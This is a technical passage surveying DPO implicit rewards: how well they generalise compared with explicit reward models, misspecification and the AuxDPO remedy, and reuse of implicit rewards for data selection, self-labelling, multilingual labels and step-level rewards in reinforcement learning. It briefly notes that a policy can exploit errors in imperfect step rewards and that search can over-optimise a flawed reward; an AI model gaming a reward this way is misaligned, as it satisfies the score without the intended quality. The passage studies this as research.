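DPO's results deteriorated from the second epoch onwards. SquaredPO prevented this, which is useful when nobody knows in advance when to stop training. But SquaredPO never did much better than the model before fine-tuning, and after one epoch, the usual length of a DPO run, DPO did as well as SquaredPO or slightly better. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible.

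## How well the implicit reward judges new answers

Developers use a reward model to score answers that nobody has labelled, so they usually test its reward accuracy on unseen preference pairs, where guessing gives 50%. DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in how they turn the model's internal state into a score, so one might expect them to judge new answers about equally well.

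### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two types using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model both ways on one of three preference datasets, and then tested it on unseen pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the three models. (Arena consists of votes by people who compared two chatbots' answers.)

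| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward model was reliably better, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the time, by an average of 3 points and a maximum of 7.

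Those datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed each one separately. In one test they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write the responses. In another they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

There were exceptions. On RewardBench, a public collection of pairs for testing reward models, the smallest model scored 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one after training on Arena. After training on HH-RLHF, it scored 61.6% with the implicit reward and 68.5% with the explicit one. The explicit model's score varied by 13 points with the training data, so the data seems to matter at least as much as the type of reward.

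Even a 3-point lead can affect the policy that developers train with the reward. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO, in which the current policy writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. The 2-billion-parameter model started with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two rounds with the explicit reward raised this to 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for the implicit reward.

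### Judging without being able to generate

One proposed explanation is that the implicit reward depends on a harder skill. It comes from a model that also writes answers, so raising the reward of correct answers means making the model more likely to produce them. For many tasks, producing a correct answer is harder than recognising one. If the model had to learn to produce correct answers before its implicit reward could recognise them, that reward would judge new answers less accurately than a separate reward model would.

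Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model's implicit reward can judge answers correctly even if the model rarely generates correct ones. Suppose we multiply a reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so the reward ranks every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer correctly. But the total probability of correct answers has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$. If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model would still need about 45 million attempts.

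Razin and colleagues tested this on a task where, as far as anyone knows, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. Each prompt describes a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. A correct answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Both responses in a pair list the points in some order, but only the chosen one is a valid route. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model once as an implicit reward and once as an explicit reward. The implicit reward judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The model behind the implicit reward didn't generate a single correct route, even for the graphs in its training data.

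This single clear counterexample is strong evidence against the claim that a verifier must first learn to generate. It doesn't show that the difference between generating and checking is harmless for DPO. Razin and colleagues allow that this difference may explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes write worse answers than those trained with RLHF.

In ordinary dialogue, too, a model can get better at judging answers while getting worse at writing them. In an experiment on HH-RLHF, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO's accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving as the policy moved away from the reference model, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In an RLHF run, reward and win rate rose together. Before the decline, though, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at a comparable KL divergence.

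### How one update spreads to other answers

If the need to generate isn't the cause, something else must be. Razin and colleagues look at what a single training step on one pair does to the reward of an answer outside the training data. To keep the formulas simple, they hold the hidden vectors fixed and train only the last layer. (The earlier example with "No" and "Never" did the opposite, moving the hidden vector and holding the output vectors fixed.)

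An explicit reward model computes its score as the inner product of one trained vector with the hidden vector at the end of the answer. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the reward of a new answer $y'$ changes by

$$\Delta r(y') = \eta\, w\, \langle h_{y'},\; h_c - h_r \rangle$$

where $h_{y'}$, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden vectors for the new, chosen and rejected answers, and $w$ is the pair's weight, the same sigmoid as in the DPO gradient. The reward rises if the model represents the new answer as more like the chosen answer than the rejected one. The words themselves don't appear in the formula. Since hidden vectors tend to capture meaning, what the model learns from "I agree" can carry over to "That's my view too".

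For the implicit reward, the simplest case is an answer of one token. The change is then

$$\Delta \hat r(y') = \eta\, \beta^2 w\, \langle h_{x'},\; h_x \rangle \big(\mathbb{1}[y' = y_c] - \mathbb{1}[y' = y_r] + k\big)$$

Here $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the hidden vectors for the training prompt and the new prompt, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Since $k$ is the same for every answer to the new prompt, it can't affect which answer ranks higher. The rest of the change depends only on whether the new answer is itself the chosen or the rejected token. Two tokens that training never used as answers therefore get the same change. Both started with an implicit reward of 0, so they stay tied and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%, however well the hidden vectors represent their meaning. Under the same conditions, an explicit model can rank new tokens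 correctly if its hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

For longer answers, each position in the new answer interacts with each position in the two training answers. Each interaction is the inner product of two hidden vectors, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the chosen one, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

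where $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "great" a probability of 0.5, "excellent" 0.4 and one other token 0.1, and that the chosen answer says "great". For a new answer that also says "great", $\rho$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42$. For one that says "excellent", it is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48$. When the hidden vectors at the two positions are similar, as they would be in two answers that mean the same thing, the step raises the reward of the first and lowers that of the second.

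This happens because words that could replace each other draw on the same total probability, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. The implicit reward can therefore give a good answer a lower score merely because it uses different words. Likelihood displacement also comes from shared parameters, but in that case the chosen answer itself loses probability.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

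Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree, and trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on them. The implicit and explicit rewards both judged every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrased responses to unseen prompts, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only 1.9% of the time.

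A score of 2% is far below chance. After training, the implicit rewards were higher for the paraphrased disagreement than for the paraphrased agreement almost every time, which fits the negative coefficients in the analysis. Razin and colleagues trained the whole network in this experiment, so the result isn't an artefact of holding the hidden vectors fixed. But they trained it repeatedly on only eight responses. Real datasets contain many wordings of the same idea, so the effect would probably be milder with them.

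They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and, separately, on RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. To test the UltraFeedback models on different wording, they paraphrased the dataset's test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. For the RewardMATH models, they used the mathematics pairs in RewardBench. To test the models on different subjects, they used mathematics and code for the UltraFeedback models, and chat and code for the RewardMATH models.

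| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better under new wording in both cases, by 47 points after training on mathematics. They also did better on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, by 10 points. Razin and colleagues explain this as another effect of wording, since a new answer from the same dataset is mostly a change of wording. That seems reasonable, but Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 points on the same dataset with other models and settings, so a 10-point gap probably isn't typical.

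The results for new subjects are harder to interpret. After training on mathematics, both types of reward scored close to chance. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward led by 10 points on mathematics and code. But Lin and colleagues got the opposite result with their 2-billion-parameter model. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which also cover mathematics and code. So the implicit reward can do as well or better on a new subject, but nobody has yet shown when to expect this, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

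They did rule out two simpler causes of the gap. An explicit model uses only the hidden vector at the end of the answer, while the implicit reward depends on the hidden vectors at every position, but the gap remained when they trained explicit models on the vectors at all positions. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but the gap remained when they removed that term.

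The explicit models also separated the two answers in a pair more widely, which accuracy doesn't measure. On unseen UltraFeedback pairs, their rewards for the two answers differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations of each model's rewards, against 0.81 for the implicit rewards. Reinforcement learning gets little signal from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything a policy writes, so an explicit reward would probably also be easier to train against.

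Explicit models also depend on wording, but less. They lost almost 9 points in the UltraFeedback experiments when the wording changed. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 released models by changing the form of chat responses but not their meaning. They measured how much confidence each model lost in the better response, defining confidence as the sigmoid of the reward margin. Replacing key words with synonyms caused a statistically significant loss in 17 of the 21 explicit models, and translating the responses did so in 18.

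By contrast, Tülu 2 DPO, a 13-billion-parameter model scored by its implicit reward, showed no significant loss under any of the ten changes. This is surprising if implicit rewards depend so heavily on particular tokens. One possible reason is that the test measures lost confidence, and a model that is unsure to begin with has little confidence to lose. Another model trained with DPO, SOLAR 10.7B, lost confidence under both synonyms and translation. The test included few DPO models and didn't control their training data, so these results don't overturn the controlled comparisons, but they do show that an explicit reward isn't automatically robust.

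How much this matters depends on the use. Paired examples of secure and vulnerable code may differ in only a few tokens, so sensitivity to individual tokens could even help, as long as the same flaw looks the same in new code.

### Matching an answer to a request

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can identify the response that suits a particular user, whereas most tests assume that one response is better for everyone. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of the same crime. They also wrote a separate prompt to suit each response, such as a request from someone drafting legal documents. A reward model should give the highest score to the response that fits the prompt. The table shows how often several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranked a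 pair correctly and how often they picked the right response out of four.

| Model | Type | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

Guessing would give 50% and 25%, so the implicit rewards did only slightly better than chance. The gap of almost 15 points between the Skywork model and the Tülu DPO model can't be attributed to the type of reward, because the two also differ in their underlying model and training data. The two Tülu models share an underlying model, and the gap between them is about half as large. But Zhou and Li didn't control the training of these models either, because they used released ones. The last row shows that an explicit reward can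 fail completely on this test.

The implicit reward may be particularly weak at judging whether an answer fits its prompt, because the log-ratio subtracts what the reference model has already learned about fit, such as that a terse definition suits a lawyer's request. Zhou and Li also scored responses with the raw log-probabilities of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, giving earlier tokens more weight. This got 61.3% of pairs right, better than either implicit reward. The models differ, so this result only hints that the log-ratio is a poor choice for this task.

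Zhou and Li also checked whether rewording the prompt changed the ranking of the four responses. The Tülu DPO model kept the same ranking across all three versions of a prompt 58.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the Skywork model. This consistency is weak evidence of good judgment, since a model whose rankings didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

### A reward that the policy can't express

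An implicit reward can fit the training pairs but generalise badly to new ones. Gopalan and colleagues describe a different problem, which more data wouldn't solve. The policy may be unable to express the true reward, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

They work out exactly which reward DPO finds instead. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, $r^*$ for the true reward and $n_{ij}$ for the number of times the data compare responses $i$ and $j$. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO finds

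$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \text{KL}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that labellers prefer $i$ to $j$, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the probability that the reward $r$ implies. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set $\mathcal{R}$. If $r^*$ lies in the set, all the divergences can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise every candidate gets some pairs wrong, and the counts decide which errors are worth accepting.

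The earlier three-response example shows how this can go wrong. Responses A, B and C had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and raising the policy's single parameter $\theta$ made A more probable and B less so. With a reference model at $\theta = 0$, and without the shared constant, the implicit rewards are

$$\hat r(A) = \beta\theta, \qquad \hat r(B) = -\beta\theta, \qquad \hat r(C) = 0$$

So C always lies exactly halfway between A and B. Both A and B are better than C, but the policy can place A above C only by placing B below C.

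DPO makes this trade when most of the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers prefer A to C 73% of the time, and fitting that requires a positive $\theta$. The comparisons that involve B push $\theta$ in the negative direction, but there are too few of them to outweigh the rest. With beta at 1 and the same unbalanced counts as before, the best fit is $\theta = 0.4$, which reverses the order of the two best responses. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change this fit.

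| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| KL-penalised optimum for the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

After DPO on the unbalanced data, the policy is worse than the reference model. The last row shows the result of maximising the RLHF objective directly, with the same one-parameter policy and beta. RLHF selects the available policy that earns the most reward, so the policy doesn't have to express the reward. With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, RLHF can't lower the average reward, because leaving the reference model unchanged is always an option.

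Better coverage wouldn't help here either, because the reference model already gives every response a probability of one third and the data include comparisons of every pair. The calculation also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, so the optimiser doesn't cause the problem.

A model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than the example's one-parameter policy, so it is hard to tell from the example alone how often real models have this problem. The example does show what DPO can do in principle, which is a reason to care about which pairs a dataset contains as well as whether the labels are right.

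### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number, or offset, to the reward of each response in the training data. With $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$ for the two offsets of a pair, the main part of the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) + \delta_c - \delta_r\big)$$

Left unrestricted, the offsets could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. So AuxDPO adds a penalty on

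$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y} \delta_y\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over all $2n$ responses in the $n$ pairs. Each gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more probable. The penalty is zero when the offsets, used as weights on these directions, cancel out. Such offsets, taken as a reward, would give RLHF no reason to move the policy away from the reference model. They can therefore take up the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, leaving the useful part to the policy.

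In the three-response example, the true reward splits into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)$$

The policy can express the first part, which favours B, and the offsets account for the second. Near the reference model, raising $\theta$ raises A's log-probability and lowers B's at the same rate, so equal offsets on A and B cancel and the penalty is zero. The sum now fits every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a large beta, which keeps the policy near the reference model, this procedure finds the RLHF solution up to a small error.

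AuxDPO was tested on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test was MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training on either UltraFeedback or pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions. Before this training, it scored 25.4%.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
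|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO came first in both columns, and its lead was larger when the training data were mostly unrelated to the test. Its 12-point gain over DPO after training on general chat data is surprising, since such data teach a model little chemistry or law. Some of the gain may come from answering in the expected form.

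Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the chosen response the higher probability on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised the Llama model's accuracy by 32% relative to its starting point, compared with 14% for DPO. DPO lowered the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO therefore also helps models judge answers, at least at these sizes.

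If misspecification is the cause, AuxDPO should help most when the policy has the least freedom. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained, running each setting with 20 random seeds. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when they trained only the last block of layers or a small set of added parameters.

The theory applies less directly to full fine-tuning. A large model has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. If so, the offsets cancel exactly only when they are all zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The version for large models avoids this by applying the penalty approximately, one batch at a time, and by keeping the offsets from shrinking to zero. Its gains may therefore come partly from a simpler effect, such as the offsets absorbing labels that the policy would otherwise overfit.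 An experiment that replaced the penalty with an ordinary limit on the size of the offsets could distinguish between the two explanations.

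## Reusing the implicit reward to score data and reasoning steps

After DPO training, the policy and its reference model can together score any response to any prompt. Researchers use these scores to choose training pairs, label new answers and reward individual steps of a solution. A model that trains on its own scores can reinforce its own errors. How serious this risk is depends on what other feedback the process uses, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

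### One reward per token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response is wrong. The probabilities are invented, and beta is 0.1.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log of the ratio | Token reward |
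|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.139 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Whole response | | | −1.24 | −0.124 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on "Sydney", although preference labels compare only whole responses. Working out which part of a response led to its label is called credit assignment.

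The split is simple arithmetic and holds for any two language models. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the terms mean if the policy is optimal. They treat each token as a separate decision with its own reward $r_t$, and write $V$ for the total reward, after the KL penalty, that the optimal policy can expect from a given point onwards. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

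A token's score is its own reward plus the change it causes in expected future reward. A harmless word can score badly if it makes a bad ending more likely.

To see whether real models assign credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Reddit summaries. They then put two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token rewards changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they show only a few examples and don't measure how often it works.

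They also tested the scores in beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. In theory, this amounts to searching for responses that score well under the KL-penalised objective. Keeping five partial responses instead of one raised win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, as expected when a search over-optimises an imperfect reward.

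### Choosing training pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute the reward margin of every pair in a labelled preference dataset. It keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and trains a different model on them.

They argue that pairs with small margins have larger weights in the DPO gradient, so the model learns more from them. But those weights depend on the model being trained, while the margins come from a separate scoring model. The sorting also uses the sign of the margin, so it first keeps the pairs where the scoring model disagrees most with the label. Some of these pairs are difficult, and others are probably mislabelled.

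The method still works reasonably well. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO on four datasets.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

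The gain over random selection is about 1 point on each dataset. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the data worked better than training on all of it, so more than half of the gain over the full dataset comes from using less data. The opposite rule, which keeps pairs with large margins because difficult pairs may be harmful, did no better than random selection.

A small subset can also leave out data that matters for some tasks. When Qi and colleagues trained explicit reward models on Skywork, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 83.5% with all the data and 61.4% with the selected tenth. On the harder chat pairs, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 77.9%. Using three different DPO models as scorers made little difference to overall accuracy, which stayed between 74.9% and 75.9%. Selection plus DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on the full dataset, but the 83 minutes don't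 include training the scorer.

The circularity is mild in this case. The scorer selects which pairs to use but doesn't label which response is better, so it can raise the proportion of labeling errors in a dataset but can't add new ones.

### Labelling a model's own answers

DICE (self-alignment with DPO implicit rewards) also uses the implicit reward to label preference pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) start with a DPO model, its reference model and a set of prompts. They run iterative DPO, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, but with 16 responses per prompt. The responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the preferred and rejected responses, and each new round uses the current policy as its reference model.

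It isn't obvious that this should help, since no new information about preferences comes in. Write $\pi_0$ for the original reference model and $\pi_1$ for the DPO model. The scorer's reward is $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. If the next round found the exact optimum for this reward, with $\pi_1$ as the reference model, the result would be

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)} = \frac{\pi_1^2}{\pi_0}$$

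Every log-ratio to the original model doubles, apart from a constant for each prompt. The result is the policy that the first round would have produced with half the beta, so the new round amplifies whatever the first one learned, including its mistakes. Real training isn't exact, though, and may still benefit from pairs that cover the policy's current outputs.

The amplification is visible in response length. With the plain implicit reward, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, set so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. They also mix in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs so that the model doesn't learn only from its own labels.

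The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For comparison, the same models also labelled their responses by writing a judgement with a score from 0 to 5.

| | Zephyr 7B, implicit reward | Zephyr 7B, written scores | Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | Llama 3 8B, written scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Round 1 | 19.0% | 15.4% | 25.1% | 20.3% |
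| Round 2 | 20.7% | 14.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| Round 3 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 20.6% | 16.9% |

The first two rounds brought large gains, and the third removed most of them. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts caused the drop. Amplified errors would explain it equally well, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Most of the early gain depended on the length correction. Without the correction or the original pairs, the first round raised Zephyr's win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the correction alone, it reached 18.9%. Adding the original pairs helped less, raising the best result over two rounds from 18.9% to 20.7%. The implicit reward carried a useful signal, but researchers had to identify its main bias, which was length, and correct for it.

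On 500 pairs from the first round, the implicit reward's labels agreed with GPT-4o's 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. This seems to conflict with the finding of Lin and colleagues that explicit rewards work better in iterative DPO. But DICE had built the pairs from the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards after the length correction, and this selection probably favours the implicit reward. The same reward improved Zephyr little when Chen and colleagues used it in PPO, where the length-controlled win rate reached only 13.3%.

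### Carrying preferences from English to other languages

Most preference data are in English. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a model trained with DPO on English data to label answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. They machine-translate 3,000 English prompts, and the model writes ten answers to each translation. To score a German answer, for example, they pair it with the original English prompt and an instruction to reply in German, then compute the log-ratio minus a length penalty. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for the German prompt.

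The English prompt keeps part of the input close to the scorer's training data. On 100 pairs per language, this method matched GPT-4o's choice on 65% of the non-English pairs, compared with 56% when the prompt was in the answer's own language and 47% when the answers were first translated into English. The low score for translation is unsurprising, because implicit rewards handled reworded answers badly in the tests by Razin and colleagues. An explicit reward model trained on multilingual data matched GPT-4o's choice on 62%. The method had selected these pairs itself, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

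Two rounds of training on these labels raised the average length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 12.3% to 16.5% and then to 18.2%. Its win rate in English also rose, from 17.2% to 21.2%. In a separate run with less common languages, the ordinary win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

Keeping the scorer's reference model fixed is another way to limit the circularity. DICE compares each new policy with the one from the previous round. Yang and colleagues instead kept the model from before any preference training as the reference, and the win rate in the second round reached 18.2%, compared with 16.7% when they used the previous policy. They tested only two rounds, so it is unclear whether a fixed reference would prevent a third-round drop like DICE's.

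### Rewarding reasoning steps

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but this doesn't show which steps of a long solution were good, and labelling every step is expensive. With the token-level split, a scorer trained on whole answers can give a reward for each step without step labels.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show what the running total of token rewards means at any point in a solution:

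$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the implicit reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. Suppose half of these have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 for a beta of 1 and 0.97 for a beta of 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. So with a small beta, a partial solution scores almost as well as its best completion. A step's reward is the change in this score when the step is added.

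The identity depends only on probabilities adding up to 1, so it holds even for a badly trained scorer. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the reward for the whole answer, but not that either is correct.

Yuan and colleagues trained scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only as correct or incorrect. When used to choose among sampled solutions to new problems, the scorers outperformed a method that labels each step by generating many continuations, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels did not improve the results further.

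PRIME puts such a scorer inside reinforcement learning. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with three copies of one model: the policy, the scorer and a fixed reference model. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each answer $o = 1$ if it is correct and $o = 0$ if not. The scorer and the reference model give every token a reward. The scorer then trains on the marks with the loss

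$$-o \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x,y)\big) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\phi(x,y))\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the scorer's parameters. This loss needs no pairs, because it treats an implicit reward of 0 as the dividing line between correct and incorrect answers. Finally, the policy trains on the token rewards and the marks together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that PRIME measures both against the average of the other answers to the same problem.

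On difficult math problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did 6.9% better with PRIME than with rewards for final answers alone, and it needed 2.5 times fewer training samples. Cui and colleagues found that updating the scorer during training was essential because a fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

PRIME is therefore much less circular than DICE, because new outside marks correct the scorer at every iteration. But the marks cover only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still gets a 1, and the scorer may learn to reward its faulty steps. According to the survey, adding up imperfect step rewards can also magnify their errors, which the policy can then exploit.

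PRIME also needs answers that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this requirement for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. It trains the scorer with the DPO loss on pairs of complete attempts at a task, using the previous version of the policy as the reference model. It then scores each action by summing its tokens' log-ratios.

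### Matching implicit rewards to explicit ones

GIFT (group-relative implicit fine-tuning; Wang, 2025) trains the implicit reward rather than using it as a source of labels. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, typically 16, and a reward model or an answer checker scores them. The method also computes each response's log-ratio. It then standardises the scores and the log-ratios separately within the group, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and trains the policy to reduce the squared differences between them.

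Suppose four responses have explicit rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and log-ratios of 3, 1, 1 and 3. After subtracting each set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both sets become 1, −1, −1 and 1, so they match perfectly. Subtracting the mean removes the term with $Z(x)$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes beta. When the match is perfect, the policy is still an optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but with a separate beta for each prompt. That beta is the standard deviation of the explicit rewards divided by that of the log-ratios, which is 0.5 in this example.

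Wang compared GIFT with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that standardises only the explicit rewards. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate with a 7-billion-parameter model was 48.8% for GIFT and 35.3% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 61.4% and 53.1%. The smaller GIFT model's answers were nearly twice as long as those of its GRPO counterpart, and it scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard with a correction for style, at 3.0% compared with 3.2%. The larger GIFT model scored higher than its GRPO counterpart on that test, at 15.3% compared with 7.7%. An outside reward scores every response in GIFT, so training can't simply reinforce the policy's own preferences, but the policy can still learn the biases of that reward.

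## Do models give secure code higher probability?

Code with a security flaw and its repaired version make a natural preference pair, with the repaired version as the chosen response. If models already gave the repaired version the higher log-probability, developers could use that score to pick out safe code without further training. The test has to use the log-probabilities themselves, because the implicit reward is zero before preference fine-tuning, when the model is its own reference.

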